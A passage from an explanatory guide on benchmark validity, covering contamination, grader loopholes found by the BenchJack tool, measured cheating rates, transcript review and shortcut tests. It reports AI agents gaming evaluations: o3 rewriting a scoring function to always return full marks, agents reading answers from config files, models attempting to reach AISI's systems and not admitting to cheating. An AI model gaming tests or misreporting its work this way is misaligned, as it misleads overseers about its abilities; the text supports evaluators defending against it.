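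The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or renamed the tables and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). This differs from the collapse on reworded MATH problems, probably because the code and its registry value stayed the same in every version. The models had to recall only one fact, rather than reproduce a whole solution as the MATH models did.

Singh's estimate applies to deliberate fine-tuning, in which the adapter was trained on each record 32 times, not to items that leak through the web. On an ordinary benchmark, a model would solve many items without earlier exposure, so exposure can't raise the score on those items.

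### Correcting an inflated score

While training a model, a developer can also prepare to correct its test score for earlier exposure. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding randomly chosen test items to the training data, each in a known number of copies. The developer then knows which items the model has seen, and can work out how a detector's score relates to the chance that an item was in the data.

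For each item $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model passed and 0 if it failed. Let $c_i$ be the estimated probability that the item was contaminated, and $r_i$ the estimated probability that the model would have passed without exposure. The corrected score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_i r_i + (1-c_i)\,y_i\right].$$

Suppose the model passes an item that is 90% likely to be contaminated, and that it would have had a 40% chance of passing without contamination. That item counts as $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$ of a pass. Unlike the mixture formula, this one keeps the contaminated items and estimates how the model would have done on them without contamination, so it can account for those items being harder than the rest.

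Wei and colleagues tested the idea on Hubble, a set of models trained in pairs. Both models in the pair they used had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, but only one had test questions from five benchmarks added to its training data. The corrected score for that model was meant to match the other model's score. As few as 10 added items were enough to calibrate a simple detector, which identified questions added 64 or 256 times almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on questions added once. Estimating $r_i$ took much more data, and only the developer can use the method.

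### Gains on items that nobody leaked

Both the correction and the single-model design compare leaked items with others from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found that leaking some items can raise scores on the others too.

The researchers first searched for semantic duplicates of test items in about 260 gigabytes of text, which included all of Olmo 3's data for the later stages of training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if the example posed a more general problem. An AI model judged the closest matches, and the researchers checked its verdicts against 190 matches they had labelled by hand.

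The judge found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the judge missed many cases in which the test problem was a special case of a longer one. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Not all of this is leakage in the usual sense. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and one of its duplicates is an ordinary function that does so. Almost any large collection of Python code will contain a similar function, and anyone learning the language would expect to practise writing one.

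The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, which were generated from logical outlines. Some versions of the model trained on exact copies of the benchmark items, and others on semantic duplicates, which for MuSR were new stories written from the same outlines. All the MuSR training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below gives accuracy on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

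| Benchmark | Trained on | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing extra | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories, same outlines | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing extra | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
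| MBPP | Nothing extra | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had trained on, but it did not improve on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, where a gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Training on non-duplicate texts that an embedding model rated as similar to MuSR items made almost no difference.

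Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it to about 28%. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo's earlier training data. On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mainly with the seen half. Training on semantic duplicates helped with both halves and raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so the gain wasn't limited to MBPP problems.

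The evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow depends on TrueDetective, which is a weak control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%. The test is so hard that a model could become noticeably better at solving mysteries without its score changing. The worked reasoning may also have taught the model a method, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

### A more realistic dose

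Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in Olmo's data. For MBPP, 40% of the 0.1% of training examples closest to each test item were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and trained a second version of each with 500 of these examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items.

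After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions did better than the clean ones on both halves of MuSR:

| Model | Lead on seen items (points) | Lead on unseen items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All three leads on unseen items are statistically significant, but Olmo's is the least certain. Its two versions were level on unseen items halfway through training, and more than half of the final gap came from a later drop in the clean version's accuracy, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models showed a clear difference by the halfway point. However, their clean versions also improved on MuSR, and the contaminated Qwen3 model did slightly better on TrueDetective too.

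The amount of exposure was realistic for each item but less so for the benchmark as a whole. The rate of duplicates came from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural equivalents, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also included duplicates for half the benchmark at once, which made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows how much this level of exposure can raise scores, but not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

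### What unseen items from the same source can show

In the MuSR experiment, exact copies raised accuracy by about 21 points, but the seen and unseen halves differed by only 0.6 points. The single-model design, which compares the two halves, would therefore have missed almost the whole effect. The correction that Wei and colleagues propose would also leave this kind of gain in place, because they regard it as part of generalisation.

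The same thing could happen if the shop kept its 100 test requests away from Alder but gave it thousands of others from the same records. Alder might learn how these customers usually write and which details usually decide a case. It could then do well on the 100 test requests but still be unable to apply the policy to an unfamiliar kind of request, such as returning a gift that someone else bought.

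Spiesberger and colleagues recommend pairing each main benchmark with a related one on which the model already does clearly better than chance, and reporting both. The shop could use requests that fall under the same policy but come from another source, such as a second shop whose records Alder has never had. If Alder's latest version improves on the first shop's requests but not on the second's, it has probably learned something particular to the first.

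### Whether training on every common task is a fault

Some AI researchers would reply that this kind of learning is a legitimate aim. A developer can try to include every common task in a model's training instead of building a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Models trained this way may be useful even if most of their generalisation is shallow. If Alder's system decides refund requests correctly because it has practised on thousands of similar ones, it still does what the shop bought it to do.

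Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a valid aim, but they want developers to say openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data. They add that covering the common tasks very well may still not be the same as handling new ones. How much that matters depends on what the buyer wants to infer from the score. After practice on similar requests, a high score is evidence that the system can decide this shop's usual requests, but much weaker evidence that it could apply a new returns policy next year.

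They also warn against using their results to debunk AI capabilities, and describe the gains as partly shallow but not illusory. After fine-tuning, Olmo 3 solved about 87% of the murder mysteries it had not seen, up from 66%. That is a real improvement at solving mysteries of this kind, whether or not it extends to other kinds of reasoning.

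## Checking whether points can be earned without doing the task

Even if a system never saw a suite's items in training, it can still get the answers during the test, which is called run-time leakage. The risk is small when the system only receives a question and returns text. But an agent can open files, run programs and often search the web, so it may find the answers in its environment or gain some control over the grader.

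Suppose the shop tests an agent on a copy of its order database. The agent could earn points without applying the refund policy in at least three ways:

- It can reach the answers, because the copied database still shows how staff decided each old request.
- The grader checks too little, for example by accepting any reply that contains the word "refund", which refusals contain too.
- The scoring trusts something the agent controls, such as a log of correct decisions that the agent can edit.

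All three have happened in real evaluations. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered an answer to a task in Cybench, a suite of hacking challenges, in a configuration file left accessible to them. Some tasks in another suite, CVE-Bench, required an agent to bring down a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability. The grader only checked whether the server was down, and several models passed without using the vulnerability, for instance by overwhelming the server with data. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always returned a perfect score. METR calls this behaviour reward hacking because models may learn it from the rewards they receive in training, although they receive none during a test.

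### BenchJack's search for loopholes

BenchJack is a tool that looks for such loopholes before anyone tests a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They built it around a coding agent and gave the agent a list of eight classes of flaw, which they had compiled from past incidents.

BenchJack first scans the benchmark's code and maps where an agent's output reaches the grader. It then checks for each class of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects. Finally, it writes and refines a program to get the highest possible score without solving any task. This program has to run the benchmark in the official way, using only information and actions available to a model taking the test. Its score shows how much of the benchmark can be exploited in practice, which can't be determined from a list of suspicious lines of code alone.

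| Class of flaw | What is wrong | A way to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader elsewhere, on a copy of the agent's work |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep answers out of its files and off the sites it can visit |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's text as code | Treat the text as data and check its format |
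| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to an AI grader | Mark off the answer clearly and add rule-based checks |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right text | Require a close match for short answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | Some items earn credit without a check of the work | Send every item through all the checks |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have changed | Produce the results where the agent cannot write |
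| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Remove them, including web access where possible |

The researchers ran BenchJack on ten well-known agent benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, web browsing and desktop computing. It found 219 flaws and scored nearly full marks on nine benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw in the shared environment can therefore matter more than dozens in individual tasks, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how much of a score can be earned without doing the tasks.

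BenchJack shows that these scores could be earned without doing the work, but not that any published score was earned that way. It was told to look for loopholes and was given the benchmark's code, whereas a model under test is told to do the task and may have no information about how the grader works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined both questions for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. An AI attacker found wrong solutions that passed on 9 of 112 tasks (8%). An AI review of 1,344 passing solutions from the public leaderboard judged 12 (0.9%) to be wrong.

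### Repairing a benchmark

The BenchJack researchers also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, then attacked them again. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found a new attack. The patches more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, this share fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

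These four benchmarks were easier to repair because they already had features such as strong isolation between agent and grader. BenchJack could easily get around the patches in benchmarks where the agent and grader ran in the same process, so those benchmarks need a new design.

A result of zero means only that this attacker found no more wrong solutions that pass the tests. In Rajan's tests on 49 coding tasks, an older AI model found such solutions for 22% of the tasks, while a newer one given the same instructions found them for 58%. An audit can also count correct solutions as wrong. When Rajan did not show the attacker the reference solution, 31% of the passing solutions it submitted as wrong were the reference solution itself.

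A repair can also make a grader reject good work. Rajan had an AI model write extra tests to catch wrong solutions, and the reference solution failed 61.9% of them. After any repair, the evaluator should rerun the reference solution and any other valid solutions available.

### How often models do this

Published rates of cheating vary widely, partly because they count different things. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* counts runs that succeeded by cheating, and gives lower bounds of 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none of these guesses was right.

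METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, the rate was about 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but RE-Bench tasks are also harder and use different scaffolding. The rate on one suite is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, even for the same model.

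Cheating rates were still high on difficult tasks in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to the article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks with explicit limits, and all five tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This figure includes failed attempts, so it cannot be compared directly with METR's 16%.

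It is not clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend and suggests that training methods matter as well as ability. But CAISI describes an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. An evaluator can also use a few impossible items to check for cheating, since any pass on one must be undeserved.

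### Scoring a run that cheated

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

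Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a fault. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. When METR left these runs out, it lost all its data for several of the long tasks that its estimate most depended on.

Another option is to close the loophole and run the item again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports doing this for BrowseComp, a suite of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. With better detection, Anthropic found 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

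### Answers that agents find on the web

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied how often web search leads an agent to a benchmark's own answers. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six medical suites and looked for three kinds of leak:

- The search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or an exam site.
- The agent opens a page containing the question or its source, but not the answer.
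- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

On MedMCQA, a suite of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the other five suites, the share was between 1% and 8%. Accuracy usually rose as soon as the agent found the answer. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% of the time one step later.

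The effect on the final score was smaller. The agent got 95% of those 507 questions right and 87% of the whole suite, which works out to about 85% on the rest. Without web search, it scored 72% on the suite, so most of the gain from searching seems to come from ordinary research. That conclusion would not hold if the questions without leaked answers were much easier, or if the detector missed many leaks.

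The paper's headline figure, that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a suite of very hard academic questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no suspicious address came up, a gap that matches the paper's figure. But the agent found leaked answers to only three questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

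Frequent leakage can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a suite based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. It had probably learned most of the answers already, perhaps because the questions were in its training data. Evaluators should therefore report both how often leaks occur and how much they change the score.

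### Running a system that does nothing

A null agent is a program that gives an empty answer to every test item without attempting any task. The evaluator looks at which items it passes. This takes almost no effort and can be done before any model takes the test. According to BenchJack's checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers, any test item that gives a null agent credit has a gap in its grading logic.

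The check can reveal a problem even when the grader's verdicts look reasonable. Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 requests deserve a refusal, and the grader only checks whether money left the account. An agent that does nothing passes all 40. If the supplier's agent scores 95 and all five mistakes are among the other 60 requests, it got 55 of those right, or 92%. The 40 passes don't show that it can recognise a request it should refuse. The shop can fix this by requiring the agent to record each refusal and the reason for it.

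An agent that picks answers at random shows how much of a multiple-choice score could come from guessing, and an agent that always gives the same answer can expose weak string matching. Neither will find loopholes that require deliberate action, such as editing a results file. Finding those takes an attacker such as BenchJack or a person who knows the grader.

The null-agent check covers part of what Zhu and colleagues ask for in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025). They distinguish task validity, which means an agent can solve the task only if it has the target ability, from outcome validity, which means a pass shows that the agent did the task. If a null agent passes an item, that item lacks at least one kind of validity. If the null agent passes nothing, the evaluator still has to check both. According to the BenchJack researchers, Zhu and colleagues inspected benchmarks by hand and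 found that some overestimated performance by up to 100%.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Isolation prevents many of these problems. The evaluator runs the agent in one environment, copies out its work, and grades the copy in a second environment that the agent cannot reach. The reference answers and grading code stay there. For coding tasks, the evaluator can also add tests that the agent never sees.

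Web access is harder to decide on because the agent may need it for legitimate work. CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install software. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new policy under which coding tests run offline, while agents in hacking tests can install software and visit approved sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that all research agents search the same closed collection of documents, which would also make their scores easier to compare.

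Isolation also has to protect the evaluator's other systems. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model persistently tried to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Telling a model not to cheat is a weak substitute for checking whether it can. METR added different warnings to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to reward-hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 95% when METR told it to use only methods the designer was likely to have intended. With so few runs, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped. Clear rules are still useful because reviewers need them to decide what counts as cheating.

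### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what an agent did during a test and often includes its written reasoning. Reading every transcript takes too long for large suites, so evaluators usually have an AI model flag suspicious ones for people to check. CAISI recommends starting with a model that flags too many transcripts, giving it the intended solution and examples of what to look for, and combining the results from several models.

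These reviewers miss cases. METR compared two methods on the same set of RE-Bench runs. An AI monitor found four cases of reward hacking, and a check of unusually high scores found three. Only two cases were on both lists. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If the methods find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{4\times 3}{2} = 6.$$

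Together, the two methods found five different cases, and the formula gives an estimate of about one more that both missed. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

Other reviewers make similar errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to detect leaked answers, and on one small suite it found 83% of the cases that people had identified, with no false alarms. Anthropic's improved review of Humanity's Last Exam found three cases that its earlier one had missed. Rajan had an AI judge decide whether new tests would block wrong solutions. Even among the tests that the reference solution passed, 38% of the verdicts he could check by running the tests were wrong. Evaluators should run the code instead of asking a model when running it can settle the question.

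Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes successful cheating.

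### Grading some of the passes by hand

A transcript can show honest work that is still wrong, so someone who knows the task should also grade a random sample of the passes. If they find no mistakes in 60 passes, the upper limit on the share of undeserved passes is about 5% by the rule of three. If 5% of the shop's 95 passes were undeserved, about 90 would remain, which is right at the manager's threshold. With so few passes, staff could regrade them all.

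The evaluator should also look at suspicious passes, such as those that took hardly any time, but count them separately from the random sample. Reviewing some of the failures will show whether the grader also rejects good work.

The share of undeserved passes an audit finds depends on the benchmark and on how strict the audit is. Rajan reviewed DeepSWE and judged fewer than 1% of passes wrong. Rajan also cites TestJack, an audit that used new tests for requirements a solution might have violated and rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passes on five benchmarks. Before grading, evaluators should therefore write down the requirements a solution must meet.

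### When looking something up is the job

Looking up an answer can be cheating in one test and what the user wants in another. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. CAISI asks whether the agent used information that would be unavailable in the real setting the test imitates. In the shop's case, an agent that looks up the refund policy is doing its job, but one that looks up how staff decided the request it is being tested on is cheating, because in real use nobody will have decided the request yet.

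Medical questions are harder to judge. A doctor asking about a new patient won't find a page that prints the question with its answer, as an agent might for an exam question. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues also count it as contamination when an agent finds the article that a question came from, even if the page doesn't give the answer. Many users of a research tool would call that a successful search. Such pages did not consistently improve accuracy in the researchers' results.

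Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. A hospital that wants a tool to find published answers could count those leaked answers as successes, but they are little evidence of whether the tool can draw the right conclusion from new trial data.

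CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up additional details about a vulnerability. Human security researchers often download a program's source code to study it, so CAISI rewrote the rules to allow that but forbid looking up published analyses or attack code. If the rules are vague or unenforced, a model that follows them strictly can score lower than an equally able model that ignores them.

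The evaluator should settle these questions before the test, state the decisions in the instructions, and block pages that contain the benchmark's answers. If people will use the system both with and without web access, it makes sense to test it both ways and report both scores. For a suite like BrowseComp, which tests the ability to search, only the score with web access would be useful.

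## Changing the cases to expose reliance on irrelevant cues

Even if no answers have leaked and the grader is sound, a system can pass a test by following a shortcut, such as approving every request that contains the word "unopened". Searching the training data won't reveal the shortcut, and a transcript may show nothing odd, because the system only reads the request and answers it. An evaluator can detect it by editing the requests and checking whether the answers change when they should.

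### Covid detectors that learned where X-rays came from

In 2020, several research groups reported AI models that could detect Covid very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way to find out what the models had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

The 408 X-rays with Covid came from a public GitHub collection, whose creators had taken them from journal articles and websites. The 112,120 X-rays without Covid came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

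The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also trained models on the Valencia images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the X-rays with and without Covid came from the same region. Those models did well on held-out Valencia images and badly on images from the original sources.

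The fall could also have happened because the Valencia images were harder to diagnose, since journals may print X-rays with unusually clear signs of disease. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps made to find the cues sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

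The researchers then tested the effect of the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with Covid and one without. The model's odds of Covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the first image, none of these swaps had a larger effect than swapping the letters, and on the second, only four did. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a patient without Covid to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the Covid images. This raised the model's odds of Covid by a factor of about 700.

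Testing at a new hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. The same differences in patient positioning appeared in both sets of images, and models could recognise a patient's sex in both. A detector could therefore use these cues at the new hospital and still do fairly well. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, though they did not measure the share directly.

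*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason so few Covid imaging models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic.

An evaluator can also check a data set for a suspected cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a model can tell the Covid images from the others, the cue predicts the diagnosis in that data set. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the Spanish Covid images on which DeGrave and colleagues' models had learned shortcuts. The check covers only cues that someone has thought of, and its result applies only to the combination of images tested.

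### Writing the pairs

Swapping the letters on X-rays is an example of a method that works for many kinds of test:

1. Name the suspected cue, for example by counting which words go with which answers in the suite.
2. Edit some items so that the cue changes but the right answer stays the same.
3. Edit others so that the right answer changes but the cue stays.
4. Make control edits of similar size that affect neither, like the random patches.
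5. Ask people who know the task to answer all the versions, without telling them which ones are edits.
6. Run the system on every version and count a pair as passed only if both answers are right.

The shop could start with one of its old requests and edit it in both ways:

| Request | Contains "unopened" | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "I bought this blender last week and the box is unopened." | Yes | Refund |
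| "I bought this blender last week and the box is still sealed." | No | Refund |
| "I bought this blender last week. The box was unopened when it arrived, and I have used the blender every day since." | Yes | Refuse |

A system that looks only for "unopened" approves the first and third requests and refuses the second, so it fails both edits. A system that approves everything passes the edit to "still sealed", so the shop also needs edits that change the right decision. Those aren't enough alone either, because a system that refuses every request containing the word "used" would correctly refuse the third request. The shop would need another edit, such as "I have not used it", to catch that system.

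### Scoring whole pairs

Suppose the shop builds a new suite of 100 requests. Eighty are ordinary, and ten contain the word "unopened" and should be granted a refund. The last ten are copies of those ten, edited so that they still contain the word but should be refused. The table compares a word matcher with a system that makes occasional mistakes.

| System | Ordinary requests right (of 80) | Originals right (of 10) | Edited copies right (of 10) | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
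|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Occasional mistakes | 71 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

Both systems get 90 of the 100 requests right, but the word matcher fails all ten pairs. Ten pairs are enough to show this weakness because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a system that fails all of them would probably pass no more than about 26% of similar pairs.

The gap can be this large only because most of the requests are not in pairs. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) examines how accuracy limits consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. If every item belongs to a set of $m$ items and the item accuracy is $a$, the consistency $C$ lies between

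$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-m(1-a)\bigr) \;\le\; C \;\le\; a.$$

At 90% item accuracy, consistency (the share of sets with no mistakes) is between 80% and 90% for pairs, and between 50% and 90% for sets of five. It is lowest when every mistake falls in a different set, and highest when the mistakes fill whole sets.

Consistency is therefore usually lower than accuracy, even for a system that uses no shortcut. If mistakes are independent, a system with 90% accuracy would get only about 59% of sets of five right. An evaluator who reports that the score "fell" from 90% to 59% is comparing two different measures. The chance level is also lower, because tossing a coin for each refund decision gets half the items right on average but only a quarter of the pairs.

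### Sentences with the same words and another meaning

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, one of the best-known tests of this kind. HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply it. A model that answers "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second gets only the first example right.

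The researchers suspected that models learned this rule from MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. Its training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut and still keep the rule.

HANS tests this rule and two narrower ones. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, and the other is that it implies any complete clause or phrase within it. For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates that fit it and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. To keep other difficulties out of the test, they avoided absurd sentences such as "The book read the student" and chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in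 the relevant constructions.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best. All four had done well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50% on both halves. Averaging the halves would also have given about 50%, hiding the pattern by making the models look as if they were guessing. A score far below chance is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a mediocre score, because a model that merely lacked the ability would have got about half of the items right where the shortcut fails.

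BERT's failure rate also varied between templates. It was never right on sentences such as "The judge called the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", but it was right 39% of the time on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor". An average over all the templates would have hidden this difference too.

McCoy and colleagues found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem. This limits what a high score on HANS can show today, because its examples come from only 30 templates, which have been public since 2019. A current model might have learned the templates without getting better at similar sentences with a different structure.

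### Contrast sets

Templates produce many examples with little effort, but the sentences are artificial. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead edited real test items from ten language data sets by hand, making small changes that usually altered the right answer. One item pairs two photographs with a sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats makes the sentence false. The researchers also changed the photographs and kept the sentence.

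A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited neighbours, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Formally, if $C(x)$ is the set of edited items near an original item $x$, and $\hat y(x')$ is the model's answer to item $x'$, the model is consistent at $x$ when

$$\hat y(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x',y') \in C(x).$$

Performance on the edited items was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. Producing roughly 1,000 edited items took one person about a week, though this varied greatly between data sets.

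Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who create a suite also write its contrast sets, because they know best which abilities it should test. The writers should list those abilities first and avoid checking a model's answers as they edit. If they do check, they may collect items that one model happens to get wrong, and the set will be a poor test of any other model.

Some of the edits also made questions harder, such as those that added steps of reasoning to questions in the reading test DROP. A model could fail one of these edited questions because it had relied on a shortcut to answer the original, or because it could handle two steps of reasoning but not three. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can add steps to other questions on which the suspected shortcut would still give the right answer. If the model fails those just as often, the extra steps are probably the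 cause.

Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can never include every close variant of an item, so it can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. In Mayo's terms, the set severely tests only whether the model relies on shortcuts that the edits would break.

### New numbers in old problems

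In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, the suite of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its problems into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp that adds to each problem a clause that should not affect the answer.

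They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

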